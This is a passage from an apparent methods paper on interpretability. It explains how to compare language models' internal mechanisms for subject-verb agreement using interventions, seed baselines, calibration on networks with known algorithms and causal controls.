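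The greatest advantage of networks over brains is that researchers can intervene on them directly. Contier and colleagues couldn't establish that their stimulation had affected the system they were targeting. In a network, a researcher can set a single activation to a chosen value, confirm that it has changed and follow the effect to the output. The researcher can then test whether a component contributes to a judgement without first establishing what its activity normally means.

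Researchers can also calibrate their measures on networks whose algorithms they know, much as Jonas and Kording recommend testing neuroscience methods on chips first. Sun and Toneva did something like this when they checked congruity on networks built to sort or to count. Suppose a new measure detects a difference in 10 of 200 pairs of networks with the same algorithm (5%) and 160 of 200 pairs with different algorithms (80%). The Bayes factor is then 16, so detecting a difference raises the probability that two networks use different algorithms from 50% to 94%. But networks built from programs may be much tidier than trained language models, where the measure could fail more often. Calibrating on small trained networks would help, but applying the rates to the largest systems of 2026 would still be extrapolation.

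### Designing a sound comparison

Imagine comparing two kinds of language model, X and Y, that both score 96% on subject-verb agreement, with ten seeds of each.

Researchers must first match the networks on individual items by comparing their internals only on pairs that both get right. They should also compare the margins by which the networks prefer the right verb. If X's margin is usually three times Y's, a difference in ablation effects may reflect only the strength of the preference. Matching pairs by margin would address this, although the conclusion would then apply only to the remaining pairs. The test should also include sentences that distinguish the known rival rules, and the researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference in accuracy they will accept.

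The next step is to use the variation between seeds as a baseline. Ten seeds of each model give 45 pairs within X, 45 within Y and 100 between them. Suppose an internal similarity measure averages 0.75 within X and 0.70 within Y. An average of 0.72 between them would give no reason to think the models differ, while an average of 0.40 would suggest a systematic difference. The 100 comparisons aren't independent, because each network appears in ten of them, so a significance test should shuffle whole networks between the groups. Plotting every pair would also help, because if the seeds of X fall into two clusters, as the question-forming networks did, their average may describe none of them.

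A low similarity between the two models might have nothing to do with agreement, so the comparison needs causal tests. The researchers could swap activations between singular and plural sentences in both models and ablate increasing proportions of the relevant components. They should report success rates as well as circuit size, because circuit size can change while accuracy stays the same.

The tests also need controls. A copy of X with its neurons reordered should count as the same, and a network deliberately given a different agreement rule should count as different. The second control matters because, as He and colleagues note, audits of networks have sometimes missed mechanisms that researchers planted in them.

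Finally, the researchers have to state the level at which they think the models differ, because each level needs different evidence:

| Claim about X and Y | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| They use different components | Agreement depends on different layers, or on a different number of heads or neurons, by more than it does between seeds |
| They represent number differently | Interventions show, for example, that one model uses a single direction for number and the other uses several |
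| They use different algorithms | Interventions on an intermediate step, such as the choice between two nouns, affect the verb in ways that only one algorithm predicts |

If X follows the head rule and Y follows the first-noun rule, changing "desks" to "desk" in "behind the desks the key" should change Y's verb but not X's. If both follow the head rule, the researchers would have to look for a finer difference, such as whether each model identifies the subject as soon as it processes "key" or only when it produces the verb. They could test this by removing the information that marks "key" as the subject at different points in the sentence and checking which removals change the verb.

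This design is practical for models with a few hundred million parameters, such as the Pythia runs that Yao and colleagues studied. It is much less practical for the largest systems of 2026, because outside researchers generally can't inspect the weights of closed models, and developers are unlikely to train such a system ten times just to measure how much the results differ between seeds.
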